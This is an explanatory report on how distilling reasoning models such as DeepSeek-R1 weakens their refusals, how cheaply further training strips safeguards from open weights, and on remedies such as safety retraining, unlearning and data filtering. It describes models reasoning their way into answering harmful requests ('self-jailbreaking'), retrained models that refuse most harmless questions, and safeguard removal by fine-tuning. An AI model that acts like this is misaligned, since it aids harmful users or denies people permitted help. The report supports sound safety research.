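# The safety of openly released distilled reasoning models whose safeguards can be removed

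## Distilled reasoning models, open weights and the safeguards on them

A distilled reasoning model is a language model trained on the worked-out answers of a stronger one. Some developers publish such models with open weights, which means anyone can download the numerical parameters (the weights) that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. This gives capable AI to people who could never afford to build it, but it also creates a safety problem, because developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, and a person who has the weights can undo that training. How much this matters depends on how much more that person could find or do with an unguarded model than without it.

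### Reasoning models

An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words of them, and then answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science to this extra computation.

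DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows where reasoning ability comes from. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe training a first version by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and earned rewards for correct final answers in the required format. The researchers gave it no examples of good reasoning. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an invitational mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and more of them contained passages that checked and corrected earlier steps.

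On a set of contest problems from 2024, the finished R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, used an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

### How distillation works

Distillation transfers skill from one model, the teacher, to another, the student. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the original form to Google researchers who worked on image and speech recognition in 2015. With today's language models, distillation mostly means a simpler method in which developers train the student on text the teacher generates.

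DeepSeek's own procedure had two steps. Its researchers gathered a large stock of problems, had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each, and kept only the solutions that were correct and readable. That gave them about 600,000 worked solutions, to which they added some 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. They then trained smaller models to reproduce this text. At each point in a solution, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the token in the example more likely. Formally, training minimises

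L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, yₜ is the t-th token of the example solution, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token after the ones before it. A student trained this way never has to find a method by trial and error, which is the expensive part.

Guo and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. When trained only to imitate R1's solutions, it solved 72.6%. Turning an existing base model into R1 cost about $294,000 at rental prices, including $10,000 for creating the training examples but excluding the cost of the base model. DeepSeek gave no figure for the distilled models, but their training took only two or three passes over a finished set of examples.

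DeepSeek published six of these distilled models, built on open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). The table compares them with their teacher model. GPQA Diamond is a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Parameters | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
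| 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| 671 billion (R1, the teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters and scored seven points lower in mathematics and nine points lower in science. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o on the AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but fell far short of it on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Distillation seems to transfer problem-solving methods more readily than knowledge, and a very small model can store little knowledge. The larger students are therefore the greater concern for biological risks.

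The order of DeepSeek's training steps also matters for safety. R1 received its main safety training in its last stage, when the developers rewarded harmless responses using a second model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The worked solutions for the students came from a version of R1 that predated this stage, and the students got no reinforcement learning of their own. Five of the six also started from base models, which had not had the instruction training in which developers usually teach refusals. Any tendency these students had to refuse must have come from the examples they imitated or from the starting model.

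DeepSeek owned the teacher model in this case, and companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner points out, and academics often distil commercial models for research without objection. A company that trains a competing product on a rival's outputs breaks the rival's terms of service, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese firms of doing so. Even then, the company gets only training data, not the rival's weights, and still has to do the rest of the training itself.

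It is not always clear whether one model was distilled from another. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they deny deliberately adding such text in the last phase of its initial training. The technique is the same with or without permission, but a company that has not given permission has no influence over how the rival trains the student model for safety or whether it publishes the weights.

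### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Newer models have surpassed R1 and the models distilled from it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models at the start of December 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed the model and published its weights on 4 November. Kimi scored 337 on a general index of capability, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By such measures, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by three months according to Raschka, or four according to Epoch AI. Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, is the highest-scoring American open-weight model, at 323. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks three other Chinese models, Tencent Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, behind Kimi among the large models.

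Reasoning has become a standard feature, and users of Kimi K3.1 Pro can choose among three levels. Few people could run that model at home, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters, but small models have improved too. In August, Willison (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, had come within a point of a 753-billion-parameter model on one index. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from distillation, but the result means that a model of modest size can now do work that recently took a very large one.

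### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Bengio and colleagues define a model as the program that processes inputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Safeguards can belong to either. A model-level safeguard is part of the weights, and is usually a learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards are measures that a company puts around a model it hosts, such as filters on inputs and outputs, staff who watch for misuse, and bans on offending accounts.

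Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek measured how much R1's training and the filtering system around it each contribute to safety. In DeepSeek's hosted service, software checks conversations for risky terms and passes suspicious ones to a second language model, which can have the reply withdrawn. On 1,120 test questions, 25.2% of answers were unsafe without this system and 8.5% with it. The share of questions that the model or its filter refused rose from 5.6% to 27.3% when the system was on. When the testers reworded the questions to get round the model's training, 85.9% of answers were unsafe without the system and 4.3% with it.

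These questions ranged from discrimination and crime to family ethics, and another language model graded the answers, so the figures are only loosely relevant to biological weapons. They also describe R1, not the models distilled from it. Still, most of R1's protection against a determined user evidently came from the filter, which a downloaded copy doesn't include. Guo and colleagues advise companies that host R1 for customers to build a similar filter, but a person who wants dangerous answers has no reason to do so. Releasing a filter with the weights wouldn't help much either, because whoever runs the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

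A model's learned refusals remain in its released weights, but they are less secure there than on a company's server. Further training can weaken them, even when it is done for a harmless purpose. Casper and colleagues hold that enough additional training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, developers can only hope to make the safeguards harder to remove. Researchers call the amount of effort required a model's tamper resistance. Instead of relying on refusals, developers can keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model lacks the knowledge.

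### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that had more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and published a corrected one, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

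Developers also cannot see how people use a model privately. Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's servers, where staff can check who the customer is, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the prompts and answers can stay there. Even counting users is hard, since people copy, modify and republish models across many countries. Casper and colleagues add that having so many people involved makes it harder to establish who is responsible when a modified model causes harm.

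Openly released models can also become more capable after release. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the R1 distillates, although its researchers expected that it would make them substantially better, and left that work to others. A developer who tests a model on the day of release therefore tests the weakest version that will ever circulate, or something close to it. The decision to publish has to be justified for every later version, including those that other people make with methods that don't exist yet.

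### What people gain from open weights

Running an open-weight model privately can hide misuse, but it also lets a hospital use AI to read patient records without sending them to another company. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names this privacy among the main attractions for businesses and researchers, along with lower prices and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was charging half what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. Once the weights are public, other companies can also offer the same model and compete on price.

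Independence from the provider has practical benefits. Three days after Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, it had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that published weights would let other organisations host the model. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, describes users whom no commercial provider was likely to serve. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal, and a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Neither example involves a frontier reasoning model, so they are better evidence for openness in general than for publishing the most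 capable systems.

Open weights directly benefit safety research, because outsiders need some access to a model's weights to examine its internal workings or test how its refusals hold up under further training. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Weights alone give only partial access, however. Open source in the full sense, as Lambert (2026) defines it in *Open Language Models*, also includes the training data and code. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can study what such a model does, but it is much harder for them to find out what it learned from.

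### Uplift and marginal risk

To weigh these benefits against the danger, one needs a measure of the danger. Almost any textbook would help a would-be attacker a little, so it is not enough to show that a model gives useful answers. Uplift is the gain in a person's chance of completing a harmful task:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other resources)

Uplift is typically measured against what people can do with an internet connection but no AI. In a hypothetical example, if 2 in 100 people would succeed at a task with the internet alone and 5 in 100 would succeed with a model as well, the uplift is three percentage points.

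Marginal risk concerns the decision to release. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and they treat risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. As a difference:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if the developer does not

A model's uplift over the internet can differ from its marginal risk. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available for download, the people in the example will reach 5 in 100 whether or not the developer releases the new one. The new model's uplift over the internet is still three points, but its marginal risk is close to zero. The marginal risk is higher if the equally capable model is hosted, because filters and account bans keep some people from using that model for harm, and an open-weight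 release would give those people a way round them.

Marginal risk is the right quantity for a single decision, but it can mislead over a series of them. Let R₀ be the risk before any release and Rₙ the risk after n releases. The marginal risks add up to the whole increase:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

If ten successive releases each raise the chance of success by half a percentage point, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk even though the total increase is five points. Companies could in principle reverse some of that increase by withdrawing hosted models, but they cannot withdraw open weights, so each open release becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer measures marginal risk.

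## Benchmark comparisons: safety before and after distillation

Researchers measure how distillation affects a model's safeguards by giving it the same harmful requests before and after distillation and comparing its answers. On most English-language tests, the distilled model is less safe, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than sixty. On Chinese-language tests, the losses are smaller, and some models improve.

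### Six DeepSeek pairs in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six distillates of DeepSeek-R1 in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, pairing each with an instruction-trained model of the same family and size. They gave every model multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content. They also asked each model risky questions directly and recorded how often it refused and how often its reply contained harmful content. A model can answer a risky question harmlessly, so a fall in refusals need not mean a rise in harmful content.

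| Pair | Refusal rate | Harmful replies | Risky content recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Math, 1.5 billion | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% | 51.5% → 54.4% |
| Qwen Math, 7 billion | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% | 70.0% → 66.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% | 69.2% → 76.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% | 91.6% → 81.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% | 87.7% → 82.1% |
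| Llama, 70 billion | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% | 87.4% → 82.6% |
| Average | 60.7% → 59.4% | 5.6% → 3.1% | 76.2% → 74.0% |

Refusals fell in four pairs, stayed level in one and rose in one. Harmful content fell in four pairs and rose only in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen pairs, where the instruction-trained models had produced none. The percentages fit a test of 463 questions, so the rise amounts to six harmful replies from the 14-billion model and four from the 32-billion one. The decline in the quality of replies was clearer. The share that Zhang, Lei and colleagues judged responsible, meaning that the reply also steered the user in a better direction, fell from 55.6% to 50.7% on average and by 13 points in two of the pairs. All the direct questions concerned discrimination or breaches of social values, such as promoting violence, so they did not test how the models handle biology.

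The baseline is also a problem, because five of the six distillates started from base models without instruction training, while the "before" model in every pair is instruction-trained. Those five pairs therefore compare two ways of training the same base model, either with Alibaba's or Meta's instruction training or by imitating R1. They cannot show that distillation removed a safeguard, because the base models had little or no refusal training to remove.

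Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama pair is a true before-and-after comparison. In that pair, the distilled model refused more often and gave half as many harmful replies. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suspect that Llama had seen little Chinese in its original training and that R1's examples helped it understand the questions. If so, the improvement should disappear when the questions are in English.

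### The 70-billion-parameter pair in English

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama model before and after distillation on four English-language tests, with OpenAI's closed reasoning model o3-mini for comparison. The table gives the share of cases in which each model behaved safely.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 distillate of it | o3-mini |
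|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 70.1% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 80.9% |
| Requests to run malicious code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 95.4% |
| Conversations that call for phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

The distillate did worse than the Llama model on every test, with the largest gap on malicious code. But the Llama model was itself a poor baseline, and both mostly trailed o3-mini by more than the distillate trailed Llama. Within the test on laws and policies, the distillate fell more than 20 points behind Llama in areas such as security risks, but did 11 points better on hateful and toxic content. It also fully answered slightly fewer of a set of harmless questions (94.8%, compared with Llama's 96.8%), so it had not simply become more likely to answer questions of every kind.

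Zhou and colleagues also graded the reasoning that R1 and a model distilled from it wrote before answering. On most of the tests, the reasoning was less safe than the final answer, so a model can work through harmful material and then refuse the request. A company that hosts a model can hide the reasoning from users, but anyone who runs the model themselves can read it. A refusal rate based on final answers therefore overstates the protection in an open-weight reasoning model.

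Unsafe answers from the reasoning models were probably worse as well. On requests that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, automated scorers rated the reasoning models' answers as more helpful to the person asking. In the phishing conversations, the average rating for persuasive skill, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.61 for Llama to 1.96 for its distillate.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper fall. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, instruction-trained models resisted 80% of the time and their distilled counterparts 20%. Among models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, the average toxicity score on provocative prompts rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. Yet these models also refused to give a verdict on 82.7% of short, harmless questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.5% for the models they came from. A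 higher refusal rate is therefore not evidence of safety unless one knows what the model is refusing.

### Why distillation weakens refusals

Training a model on a new task changes weights set by earlier training and can erase what the model learned from it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had already trained for safety before DeepSeek trained it on R1's solutions. Kini and colleagues looked for signs of forgetting by measuring how far each reasoning model's output probabilities had drifted from its baseline's on safety-related prompts. Models that had drifted further had often lost more safety, but this is only a correlation, and any model that learns to reason at length will drift.

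The five distillates that began as base models probably refuse weakly because the 800,000 examples they were trained on contained too few refusals to teach them to refuse. Forgetting cannot be the main reason, because these models had little refusal behavior to forget.

#### The format of the training examples

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran a cleaner test of whether models forget their safety training. They trained small instruction-trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each to imitate a larger model of its own family on harmless instructions, and tested their safety before and after. Most safety scores were worse after this training.

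Both students answered more harmful requests after distillation, and the increase was larger when the training examples used a chat template. The template wraps each example in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Training the Gemma student with these markers raised the share of harmful requests it answered on one test from 16.0% to 51.4%, while training without them raised it to 19.2%. On another test, the Llama student's share rose from 12.2% to 39.8% with the markers and to 29.8% without them.

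Budathoki and colleagues then compared the internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the original and distilled models, using a measure that equals 1 when the two patterns point in exactly the same direction. Gemma scored 0.99 after training without the markers and 0.53 after training with them, and Qwen's results were almost identical. The researchers attribute the lower score to models learning to refuse in the chat format, so that later training in that format interferes most with what they learned.

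Leaving out the markers also roughly halved the Llama student's gain in general ability, and the safety advantage became less consistent when the format of the test questions changed too. The students had only two or three billion parameters, and none of the training material was long reasoning, so the finding may not carry over to models like the R1 distillates.

#### Copying answers without the policy behind them

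Distillation can make a model less safe even when it is trained on a safe model's refusals, so the harm does not always come from training material unrelated to safety. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on about 28,000 responses by OpenAI's o1-mini to harmful prompts in ten languages, then tested them on different prompts. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama, though Llama's increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

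Zhang, Liu and colleagues think that o1-mini refuses because of an internal policy or chain of reasoning that the student has no access to, so the student copies the wording without learning the rule. They found some indirect support for this in the training material. By an automated count, a third of o1-mini's responses were careful replies that engaged with a sensitive subject but stopped short of anything dangerous. A student that cannot tell why such a reply was acceptable may learn only that engaging with the subject is fine. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, Llama's unsafe rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both lower than before any training. Gemma's was still 12.0%, more than double its starting rate.

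This experiment does not rule out forgetting, because all three students also got worse at school mathematics, by between five and eight points, which suggests that the training damaged more than their refusals. The training material was also not the kind of long-form reasoning that DeepSeek used.

Learning only from a teacher's finished text may harm a model more generally. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 121 models, including some that different developers had distilled from the same starting point. One test measured whether a model still handled ordinary language tasks correctly after small, misleading changes in wording. Distillation from R1 cut the score from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. Another distillation method, used for the Cogito models, did far less damage to one starting model and improved the other. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the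 student gets corrections on text it has written itself, and they argue that a student that only imitates the teacher's text becomes overconfident and brittle. The test did not involve refusals, so it bears on safety only by analogy, but it suggests that the damage comes from the method chosen and not from distillation as such.

Distillation can also transfer unsafe behaviour from teacher to student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes experiments with AI agents in which this happened even after researchers had filtered the training data. In one setting the student's rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points, although results varied widely between training runs. Nobody has shown that this happened with R1, but these results mean a developer cannot establish a student's safety by inspecting its training text.

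#### Reasoning that justifies compliance

The explanation with the strongest experimental support concerns the reasoning itself. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models, including two R1 distillates, on 313 plainly harmful requests. The models they came from gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. The reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%, although their additional training covered only subjects such as mathematics, science and code.

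In many of these cases, the model's reasoning included an innocent motive that the user had not mentioned. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model generated reasoning that this was a serious crime, but that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. It then answered the question. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the "jailbreak" prompts that users write to try to get around a model's refusals.

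Forgetting does not explain this pattern well. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning. Three of the models also answered correctly at least 95% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the requests were safe. The models had not copied the excuses from their training material either. The researchers found no phrases typical of these excuses in the small set of 1,000 examples used to train one of the models, s1.1, to reason.

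Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses caused the compliance or merely accompanied it. Whenever s1.1 wrote a sentence that made an excuse, they had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, then compared how the two sentences affected its internal activity. Over 102 cases, the excuses raised a measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed neither by more than 0.2. In a separate test, artificially strengthening the signal for perceived harm after an excuse brought refusals back.

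The self-jailbreaking explanation has better evidence than the others because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But self-jailbreaking accounted for only about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so forgetting or something else must explain the rest.

### Retraining distillates to refuse

If distillates are unsafe mainly because they were never trained to refuse, or have lost that training, a modest amount of further training should help. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained five of the R1 distillates on 15,000 examples of refusals written by R1 itself. R1's reasoning often identified a risk, but the model answered anyway, so the researchers instructed it to refuse whenever it found a clear risk and discarded any response that did not.

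The retrained models almost entirely stopped complying with undisguised harmful requests. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). Under an automated attack that keeps rewording a request, its score fell from 0.73 to 0.27, so a determined user could still get some harmful answers. Average scores in mathematics, science, coding and truthfulness hardly changed.

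The cost appeared elsewhere. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of safe requests as slight, but their own results for a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them show otherwise, especially for the smaller models:

| Parameters | Harmful requests fully refused | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% → 85.5% | 78.4% → 18.4% |
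| 7 billion | 35.5% → 98.0% | 90.0% → 9.6% |
| 8 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 90.8% → 56.8% |
| 14 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 94.0% → 74.8% |
| 32 billion | 26.5% → 81.0% | 94.0% → 79.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned to refuse nearly everything that looked sensitive. Users who keep getting such refusals have a good reason to go back to the original model.

These wrongful refusals seem avoidable. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) used the same instruction to have R1 write refusals, but trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on just 1,000 safe responses and added 100 harmless questions with ordinary answers. Their version wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless questions. In other experiments without the added harmless questions, wrongful refusals rose as high as 54.7%. The RealSafe-R1 examples were all refusals,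 which probably explains much of the result in the table.

The same team's main finding, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), is that safe answers are not always good training data. They first had R1 respond to harmful requests without special instructions, kept the responses that an automated filter classified as safe, and trained the 7-billion-parameter distillate on them. The rate of harmful answers to undisguised requests fell from 60% to 20%, but the rewording attack still succeeded on 27 of the 50 test questions (54%), down from 33 (66%).

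The reason was that many of the safe responses wavered before reaching their conclusion. They rejected the harmful core of a request but were unsure about its framing, such as whether to play a character the user had asked for. The filter passed these responses because they contained nothing harmful, and their share of the training material doubled from 33% to 66%. Removing every other fault the researchers had identified made no difference to safety, but also removing the wavering cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

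Filtering out every flawed response would have left less than 7% of the material, so Zhang, Loye and colleagues changed the instructions to R1 instead. They told it to refuse harmful requests immediately and not to look for other ways of fulfilling them. Across four models, the rewording attack succeeded 76% of the time before any retraining, 63% after training on R1's ordinary safe responses and 13% after training on its responses to the new instructions. Training on short reasoning written by GPT-4o worked about as well. Training on a stock refusal without reasoning did not work as well. The attack still succeeded 64% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter distillate, and the 32-billion-parameter one lost 40 points on a mathematics test. Some reasoning about safety seems necessary, but more of it gives the model more chances to reason its way to complying, which is consistent with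 what Yong and Bach observed.

Yong and Bach needed even less material. They repeated s1.1's training but added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the original 1,000 on science and mathematics. The model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. Excuses still appeared in about 37% of its safe responses, but it no longer acted on them. Yong and Bach added the examples during the reasoning training, not afterwards, so this remedy is for the developer who does the distilling. Since it requires so little extra data, the effort involved is hardly a reason to publish a distilled model without any safety training.

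The source of the safety examples affects how much safety training weakens a model's reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that examples written by a model from another family improved an R1 distillate's safety by 25.3% but weakened its reasoning, while examples that a model had generated itself left its reasoning intact. Mixing in ordinary reasoning problems can also limit the loss. Zhang, Lei and colleagues did this with about 50,000 examples for the whole R1 family. The six distillates' average refusal rate in Chinese rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Coding scores dropped by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

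### What a refusal score leaves out

Refusal benchmarks measure whether a model answers and, at most, how harmful the answer looks. In most of these studies, another language model graded the replies. The grader can detect that a reply contains instructions, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Zhou and colleagues' helpfulness ratings have the same limit, because the scorers predict how useful a reply will seem to a reader. A fluent but mistaken answer about a pathogen could receive the same score as a correct one.

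The seriousness of a failure to refuse therefore depends on the model's technical knowledge. If the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model fails to refuse a technical request in biology, its answer may be of little use. The same failure in the 70-billion-parameter model is more worrying, even if the two models have identical refusal rates.

The benchmarks also disagree on which model sizes are safest. On harmful prompts taken from real conversations, the refusal rate of the untreated distillates that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested fell with model size, from 78.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49.6% at 32 billion. On requests that researchers had written for testing, the larger models gave less harmful answers than the smaller ones. Few published results cover biological requests separately, so a model's average score is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

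The repaired models have been tested against cleverly worded prompts but not against deliberate retraining, which Yong and Bach leave for future work. Their results give little reason to expect the repairs to survive it, because training on 1,000 harmless examples undid most of the refusals that Alibaba had trained into their starting model, and a repaired distillate's refusals are stored in the same kind of weights. Safeguards designed to survive modification need separate tests. A person who wants a model without the repair does not need to modify one, because DeepSeek's original distillates are still available to download.

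## Modification experiments: which safeguards come off and which last

Refusal training on an open-weight model is easy to undo, and the model loses little ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests done at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b. Further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0%, while its score on doctoral-level science questions held steady. The research organisation FAR.AI found that a 70-billion-parameter R1 distillate also loses its refusals after further training, and that the hazardous ability of models without refusals grows with their size.

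Researchers often measure the effort of removing safeguards in training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights shift slightly. Casper and colleagues report that further training has repeatedly undone safety training within dozens of steps, and that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. People without the skill to do this can download one of the thousands of modified models that others have published.

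Safety tests that rely on prompts alone understate the risk from an open-weight model. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested how readily a Chinese open-weight model answered sensitive questions about biology and cyberattacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the results as a lower bound. Anyone with the weights can use the testers' prompts and also modify the model, so they can get at least as much out of it as the testers did. CAISI left every model's refusal training in place, so its figures don't show how much more a user could get by modifying the model.

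### Suppressing knowledge after training

Refusal training teaches a model not to use some of what it knows. Unlearning is a more ambitious approach that tries to take the knowledge away. The developer gathers one set of text on the subject to remove and another on what the model should keep, then trains the model to get worse at the first and stay good at the second. The simplest version minimises

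L = L_keep − L_remove

where each term measures how badly the model predicts the text in that set. Other versions push the model towards random guessing on the unwanted subject. A third group, which includes a method called circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that the subject normally produces. Some researchers add tamper-resistant training, in which they simulate attempts to restore the knowledge and train the model to withstand them.

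The inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards survive retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues write that in other researchers' tests, the best safeguards last only several hundred steps of retraining, and the longer-lasting ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. This is partly because each inventor prepares the model for a narrow range of tampering, so it fails against other kinds. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tests for such safeguards, also found that most current defences added after a model's initial training fail.

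An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain these failures. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to be removed.

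The bilingual model's weights evidently still held much of its Korean, although its outputs showed none of it. So a developer can't show that a model has forgotten a subject by asking it questions. The practical test is to measure how quickly the model relearns the subject.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Since knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer may do better to keep the model from learning it. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from hundreds of millions of documents or more. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of filtering dangerous biology out of this text. The team, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all with the same design and the same amount of text. Only one was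 trained on the unfiltered collection.

The filter began with a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of a smaller one used at the end of training. In a less strict version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the smaller collection and restored those it classified as harmless. This check used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

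O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer, although random guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter format, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not drop noticeably.

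The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Retraining on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

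O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, expecting this to make them even harder to retrain than models that had simply never seen the real material. It brought no clear benefit over filtering alone. Models trained on the false documents often scored higher on the questions, possibly because they had learned enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

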